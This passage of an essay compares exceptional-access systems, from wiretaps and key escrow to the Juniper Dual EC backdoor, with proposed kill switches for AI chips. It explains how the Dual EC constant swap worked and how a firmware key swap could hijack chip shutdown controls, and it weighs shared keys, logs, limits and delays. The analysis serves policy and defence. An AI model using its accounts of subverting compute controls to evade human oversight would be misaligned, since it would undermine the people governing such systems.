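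If the argument is right, a system with exceptional access is less secure than the same system without it, but the 1997 paper was fairly cautious about how much less. It accepted that somebody might run a particular escrow system in a relatively secure way, though often at "tremendous costs to the user". The 2015 paper called the new proposals "unworkable in practice" and compared them to a rule that every airliner must be controllable from the ground. Such a rule might help against a hijacker or a suicidal pilot, but nobody takes the idea seriously because of its cost, complexity and risk. The comparison fits a kill switch in a chip better than it fits a wiretap, although it overstates the danger, because a data centre that stops working is less dangerous than an airliner that loses control in flight.

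### What defenders of access reply

As director of the FBI, James Comey asked for a front door. He accepted that adversaries would exploit any vulnerability they found, but he thought this was a reason to design interception in from the start. He saw the alternative as "a patchwork solution when law enforcement comes knocking after the fact".

This is a good argument against improvised access, but it doesn't answer the critics, who were comparing designed access with no access at all. Which comparison is right depends on what governments would do if they were refused designed access. If they would force their way in anyway, by court order or by hacking, Comey's is right and a planned mechanism may well be safer.

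Defenders can also point to escrow that already works. Many companies keep copies of the keys to their employees' laptops, and a fraud investigator who wants to read a trader's files can serve a notice on the bank. The 2015 group agreed that this works tolerably well. The 1997 report explains that a supervisor usually knows the person asking for the key, the owner can know about the request, and hardly anyone needs the key within two hours. Corporate escrow is therefore evidence that access can be safe enough when it is local, open and slow. A licensing office for exported chips could be designed to be open and slow, but it could hardly be local.

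A third reply is that the benefits of access are worth the added risk. In 1992 the FBI warned that, within three years, no more than 40% of its wiretaps might be intelligible. That did not happen, and the 2015 group judged that the police had much better surveillance than in the 1990s. Encryption may still obstruct some investigations, but the failed forecast is a reason to ask for evidence when officials say they need a new power.

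### Why so few hijacks are known

Phone companies in most countries run interception systems every day, but few hijacks are publicly known. Abelson and colleagues wrote of "a small but troubling number of cases". Apart from the Greek affair, their main example was Telecom Italia, where insiders appear to have enabled the wiretapping of some 6,000 people between 1996 and 2006, including judges, journalists and politicians. The motive seems to have been money, possibly through blackmail. If hijacks were common, one might expect more court cases, more accounts from defectors, and more politicians' phone calls leaked to newspapers.

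The objection is serious, and the critics can't refute it with the cases they have. But victims of a hijacked wiretap have nothing to notice. The Italian tapping lasted about ten years, and the Greek taps came to light because the intruders made a programming mistake. An intruder who made no such mistake would not be on the list. The NSA found security problems in every wiretap-ready exchange that manufacturers submitted to it, but that shows how many exchanges somebody could have broken into, not how many anyone did. So the short list is compatible with either a low rate of hijacks or a fairly high one.

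Remote-disable systems are different because victims find out as soon as a hijacker uses one. In Austin, they phoned the dealer when their cars would not start. A long period without known hijacks would therefore be better evidence of safety for a kill switch than for a wiretap. It would be good evidence that the system was safe from vandals and disgruntled employees, but much weaker evidence that no government had stolen a signing key and was saving it for a war.

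### Signed commands and the Juniper firewalls

People who propose controls for AI chips usually add that a chip would accept only commands with a valid signature. An attacker could get around this by stealing the signing key. The makers of the malicious programs Stuxnet and Duqu 2, for example, used code-signing keys stolen from legitimate companies. But an intruder at the American network equipment maker Juniper Networks used a subtler method that required neither a stolen key nor a forged signature.

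On 17 December 2015 Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls. These devices control what may enter an organisation's network and also run its VPN connections. The code included a hidden password that let anyone who knew it log in as administrator. Another change let someone recording VPN traffic decrypt it. The Star's *Juniper breach mystery starts to clear with new details on hackers* (2021) lists telecommunications companies and US military agencies among the customers potentially exposed to years of spying.

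In *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (2016), Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues took apart successive versions of ScreenOS to find out how the decryption worked. They found that somebody had made a tiny change, replacing a constant in the random-number generator.

Encryption software needs random numbers to make keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. ScreenOS used a generator called Dual EC, which the NSA had designed and NIST had made a federal standard. It has two public constants, P and Q, which are points on a particular curve. Anyone can multiply such a point by a whole number and get another point on the curve. Working backwards, from the two points to the number, is infeasible. The generator holds a secret number s and does this each time:

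1. It calculates s × Q and outputs 30 of the 32 bytes of the resulting point's first coordinate.
2. It calculates s × P and keeps the first coordinate of that point as its next secret.

Now suppose that somebody knows a number d for which P = d × Q. He sees one output and tries all 65,536 possibilities for the two missing bytes, which gives him s × Q. Then he multiplies by d:

d × (s × Q) = s × (d × Q) = s × P

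The first coordinate of s × P is the generator's next secret, so he can now calculate every number it will produce. Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out in 2007. Whoever chooses Q can arrange to know d, the number that makes this attack possible. In September 2013 The New York Times, working from the Snowden documents, strongly implied that the NSA had built the weakness in on purpose.

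Juniper told its customers not to worry, saying that it had picked its own Q and passed Dual EC's output through an older generator, so no attacker would see the raw numbers. Checkoway and colleagues found that the older generator never ran. The two parts of the program shared a counter that tracked how much output had been produced. Dual EC set the counter to its final value, so the program skipped the older generator as if the work were complete.

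Other changes in the same 2008 release also happened to help an eavesdropper. For example, each VPN connection begins with a random number that anyone on the line can see. Juniper lengthened it from 20 bytes, too few for the attack, to 32, more than enough. Checkoway and colleagues tested the attack on a Juniper device they had bought. They installed a Q whose d they knew, recorded VPN connections, and decrypted each one using only its own traffic.

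In 2012 an intruder who could edit Juniper's source code replaced Juniper's constant Q with another. Juniper then built its official releases from the altered code and distributed them for more than three years, so when it issued its statement in 2013, its products no longer used the Q it had picked. A customer who checked that an update came from Juniper would have correctly confirmed that it did, and would still have installed the intruder's Q.

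An AI chip would have a similar constant, the public key against which it checks commands. Someone who could edit the chip's firmware before the manufacturer signed it could swap that key for his own. Every chip running that firmware would then accept commands he signed. The chance of discovery would depend on how often the issuer used the genuine key. If chips needed a new licence every month, genuine licences would start failing and people would investigate. To stay hidden, the intruder would have to make the chip accept both keys, a larger change that a reviewer would be more likely to spot. An emergency shutdown key might sit unused for ten years, so the swap could go unnoticed until a government tried to shut the chips down.

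Nobody has shown that Juniper's original Q gave anyone a way in, so the Juniper case is not a proven hijack of exceptional access. Checkoway and colleagues could not tell whether the NSA or anybody else knew its d. Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* later reported, from employees' accounts, that the Pentagon had tied some future contracts to the use of Dual EC. It also reported that APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, had made the 2012 change, citing two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document. CyberScoop notes that nobody has publicly confirmed who was responsible, though Juniper's general counsel blamed a "sophisticated nation-state hacking unit" in a 2020 letter to Senator Wyden. It is also unknown what the intruders read, because Juniper said it had no way to detect whether anyone had used the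 weakness.

Juniper's first repair simply restored the old Q. If somebody held the key to it, the repair gave them back their access. The company did not promise to remove Dual EC until the press had covered the researchers' findings.

*Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, a later article on the same research, concludes that an intruder can take over an existing access mechanism much more easily than add one to clean software, which would take extensive changes, each of which someone might notice. The article asks anyone who proposes exceptional access to prove that nobody could subvert the mechanism as the intruders subverted ScreenOS, which hardly any software company could do. A proposer could at least state who reviews changes to the stored keys and how outsiders could check that the published key is the one in the chip.

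### Sharing the keys

Suppose that a single office holds the key that signs shutdown commands, and that a thief has a 2% chance of getting it in any year. The figure is only an illustration, since nobody has the data to estimate it. The chance that the office loses the key at some point within ten years is

1 − 0.98^10 = 18%

Now suppose that three offices each hold a share of the key, and that signing takes any two of them. The offices replace their shares every year, so a share stolen last year is useless. A thief has to get two shares in the same year:

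3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ = 0.12% per year

1 − (1 − 0.0012)^10 = 1.2% over ten years

Sharing the key cuts the risk to about a fifteenth of what it was, but much of that reduction depends on replacing the shares every year. If the offices kept the same shares for ten years, a thief could collect them one at a time, and the risk would be almost 9%.

This calculation assumes that a break-in at one office makes a break-in at another no more likely. Suppose instead that there is also a 1% chance each year of a flaw that affects all three offices at once, for example in signing software that they all use:

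1 − 0.99^10 × (1 − 0.012) = 11%

Most of the benefit is gone, and adding a fourth office or a tenth would hardly help, because the common flaw alone accounts for 9.6%.

Splitting a key among several holders can leave a shared flaw that is easy to overlook. The Clipper chip's keys were split between two escrow agencies, but a single workstation generated the whole keys. Abelson and colleagues warned in 1997 that whatever machine reassembles a split key for the police becomes a new weak point. Newer methods remove that weakness by having each holder sign separately, so nobody ever assembles the key. They don't help if all the holders trust the same forged order from a ministry.

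Shared control would probably have stopped the man in Austin, who had one colleague's password and would have needed a second person to approve each car. It might have stopped the attack on Viasat if the modems themselves had required two signatures, but not if a server had checked them, because the intruders controlled the servers. It would have made no difference in Athens, where the intruders never submitted an order for anyone to approve, or at Juniper, where the eavesdroppers didn't need to send commands. Clipper's keys were shared, but Blaze could still forge the field that was supposed to give the police access.

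In an emergency, officials would have to reach two key holders, possibly in the middle of the night. Requiring two of three holders is better than requiring both of two, since one office may be closed or offline. Abelson and colleagues estimated that splitting a key in half at least doubles the cost of keeping it. They also said the pressure for quick answers remains however many pieces there are.

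### Logs, and leaving the function out

Pay Technologies had a log that the intruder in Austin could not alter. It led the police to a suspect, but it did not prevent any cars from being immobilised. In Athens, a copy of the log on another machine would have missed the commands that the intruders gave with logging switched off, but it might have preserved the record of how they first got in. Spinellis thought logging and proper procedure were severely lacking there. With better logs at the American carriers, investigators would at least have known what the hackers had copied.

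Logging barely slows staff in an emergency, because they can act immediately and account for it later. For the same reason, it rarely prevents harm. Most of the KA-SAT modems went offline within 45 minutes, and even a perfect log would only have recorded the loss.

A more drastic safeguard is to leave the function out until somebody needs it. The Greek police were not yet using Vodafone's interception software, so Ericsson could have left it out of the upgrade. That would have made the intruders' work harder, though perhaps not impossible. Juniper is a clearer example, since the previous version of ScreenOS had worked without Dual EC, and leaving it out would have given the intruders no constant to swap. The American carriers and the Texas dealer used their systems regularly and could not have left them out. Intruders disabled Viasat's modems even though the modems never had a disable function.

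This safeguard would nearly rule out a kill switch, because a government that discovered a dangerous AI system would not have time to design one. A manufacturer could write the firmware in advance and keep it off the chips until a court approved its use, but owners would then have to install it, and the owner of smuggled chips would not. If the manufacturer could install it without the owner's help, that ability would already be a kill switch.

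### Open designs and outside tests

Clipper is the strongest case for publishing a design. If the full details had been public, outsiders could have calculated, before the factory made any chips, that the 16-bit check was easy to defeat. Officials claimed to have known this all along, so publication might not have changed the design, but it would have forced them to defend it earlier.

Publishing a design helps only if someone examines it and others act on the findings. Dual EC was a public standard, and Shumow and Ferguson publicly explained its danger in 2007, but Juniper still shipped it in 2008. Cisco's wiretap design had been public for several years when an IBM researcher found it insecure in 2010, and by then several European carriers had installed insecure versions. Even careful readers can take years to find a flaw. Abelson and colleagues mention a well-known method for proving identity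 over a network, which Needham and Schroeder published in 1978. Another researcher found a flaw in it 17 years later.

Publishing costs no time in an emergency. It also gives attackers a map, but the intruders in Athens evidently had a good one already.

An outside tester examines the product itself, which may differ from its published design. Blaze did this with the Tessera card, although the government had not asked him to look for weaknesses. A tester might also have found that Viasat's modems would run a program without checking its signature, as Santamarta did after the attack. The person who misused the Austin system did so with a colleague's password and didn't need to find a flaw.

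An accredited laboratory certified ScreenOS with the older generator as its source of random numbers, and failed to notice that this generator never ran. Better testing would have caught that. Examining the random numbers could not have revealed the swapped constant, because the output looked exactly as random as before to anyone without the key. The only way to find the change was to compare the program with a trusted copy. A test in Athens in 2003 would also have missed the tampering, because the intruders did not alter Ericsson's software until a year later. Repeated checks on the live system are therefore more useful than a certificate issued before the sale.

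Outside testing takes time. If the emergency is a flaw in the switch itself, the issuer must either wait for the testers or release a fix that no outsider has examined.

### Limits and delays

The 1997 report distinguishes between how much the police can open with one released key and how much a thief can open by stealing the recovery agent's own key. A designer can limit both, and can limit shutdown commands in similar ways. One order might cover a single chip, a data centre or a whole country, and the signing system might refuse to sign more than a certain number of orders per day.

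A limit of five cars a day would have kept the damage in Austin to a handful of customers, presumably until the dealer could change its passwords. At a limit of 500 modems an hour, wiping 40,000 modems would have taken 80 hours instead of less than one. But the limit has to be somewhere the intruder can't change it, for example in a separate signing machine that must approve commands before the modems accept them. In Athens a limit would have been useless, because any reasonable limit would have allowed a hundred or so targets on the country's largest mobile network.

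Limiting how many chips one order can shut down would slow a hijacker, but it would also slow a government in the emergency that supporters of a kill switch have in mind. If a dangerous AI system were running on 30,000 chips and each order could cover only 1,000, officials would need 30 orders, perhaps with two signatures on each.

Delaying an action and notifying the owner first is the one safeguard that a wiretap cannot have, because telling a suspect about a wiretap would make it pointless. Notice was therefore never available for Clipper, Vodafone's exchanges or the American carriers. Abelson and colleagues called the vigilance of the key's owner the "first line of defense" against misuse, and secret access removes that defense.

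A kill switch doesn't need that secrecy, because the owner will find out when the machines stop. If the boxes in Austin had given a day's warning, the first customers would have phoned the dealer before their cars were disabled. Delaying only shutdown commands would not have helped Viasat, because the intruders used ordinary maintenance commands and their own program. The modems would have had to delay every software change, including urgent security fixes.

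Expiring licences already work roughly like this, because a renewal that fails to arrive serves as notice. Delaying a direct command by a day or a week gives a smuggler time to disconnect his chips and leaves a dangerous system running. Designers could let officials skip the delay in an emergency, but a hijacker would always claim an emergency.

It is hard to say how much any of these safeguards would have protected the American carriers' wiretap systems, because the public record doesn't show what the hackers did inside them. The table therefore mentions the carriers only where the answer is reasonably clear.

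| Safeguard | Would probably have stopped or limited | Would not have stopped | Cost in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared control of keys | Austin; Viasat, if the modems checked both signatures | Clipper's forged fields, Athens, Juniper | Time to reach a second holder |
| Logs the operator cannot alter | None outright; might have helped investigators in Athens and at the carriers | Austin, Viasat | Almost none |
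| Function left out until needed | Juniper; possibly Athens | The carriers, Austin, Viasat | The function may be missing |
| Public design | Clipper's weak check, if officials had listened | Athens, Austin, Juniper | None |
| Limit on devices per order | Austin; Viasat, if the intruders could not lift it | Athens, Juniper | A broad shutdown takes many orders |
| Delay with notice to the owner | Austin | Viasat; unusable for any wiretap | The whole length of the delay |
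| Outside testing | Clipper's weak check; possibly Viasat | Athens, Austin, Juniper's swapped constant | Corrections wait, or go out untested |

Limits and delays hinder a government as much as a hijacker, because a device can't distinguish between their orders. Shared control hinders a hijacker more, since the rightful issuer can get another holder's approval with a phone call, while a hijacker has to break into another system. This advantage shrinks as the holders have more in common, which may be a problem if one government chooses them all and one company supplies their signing software.
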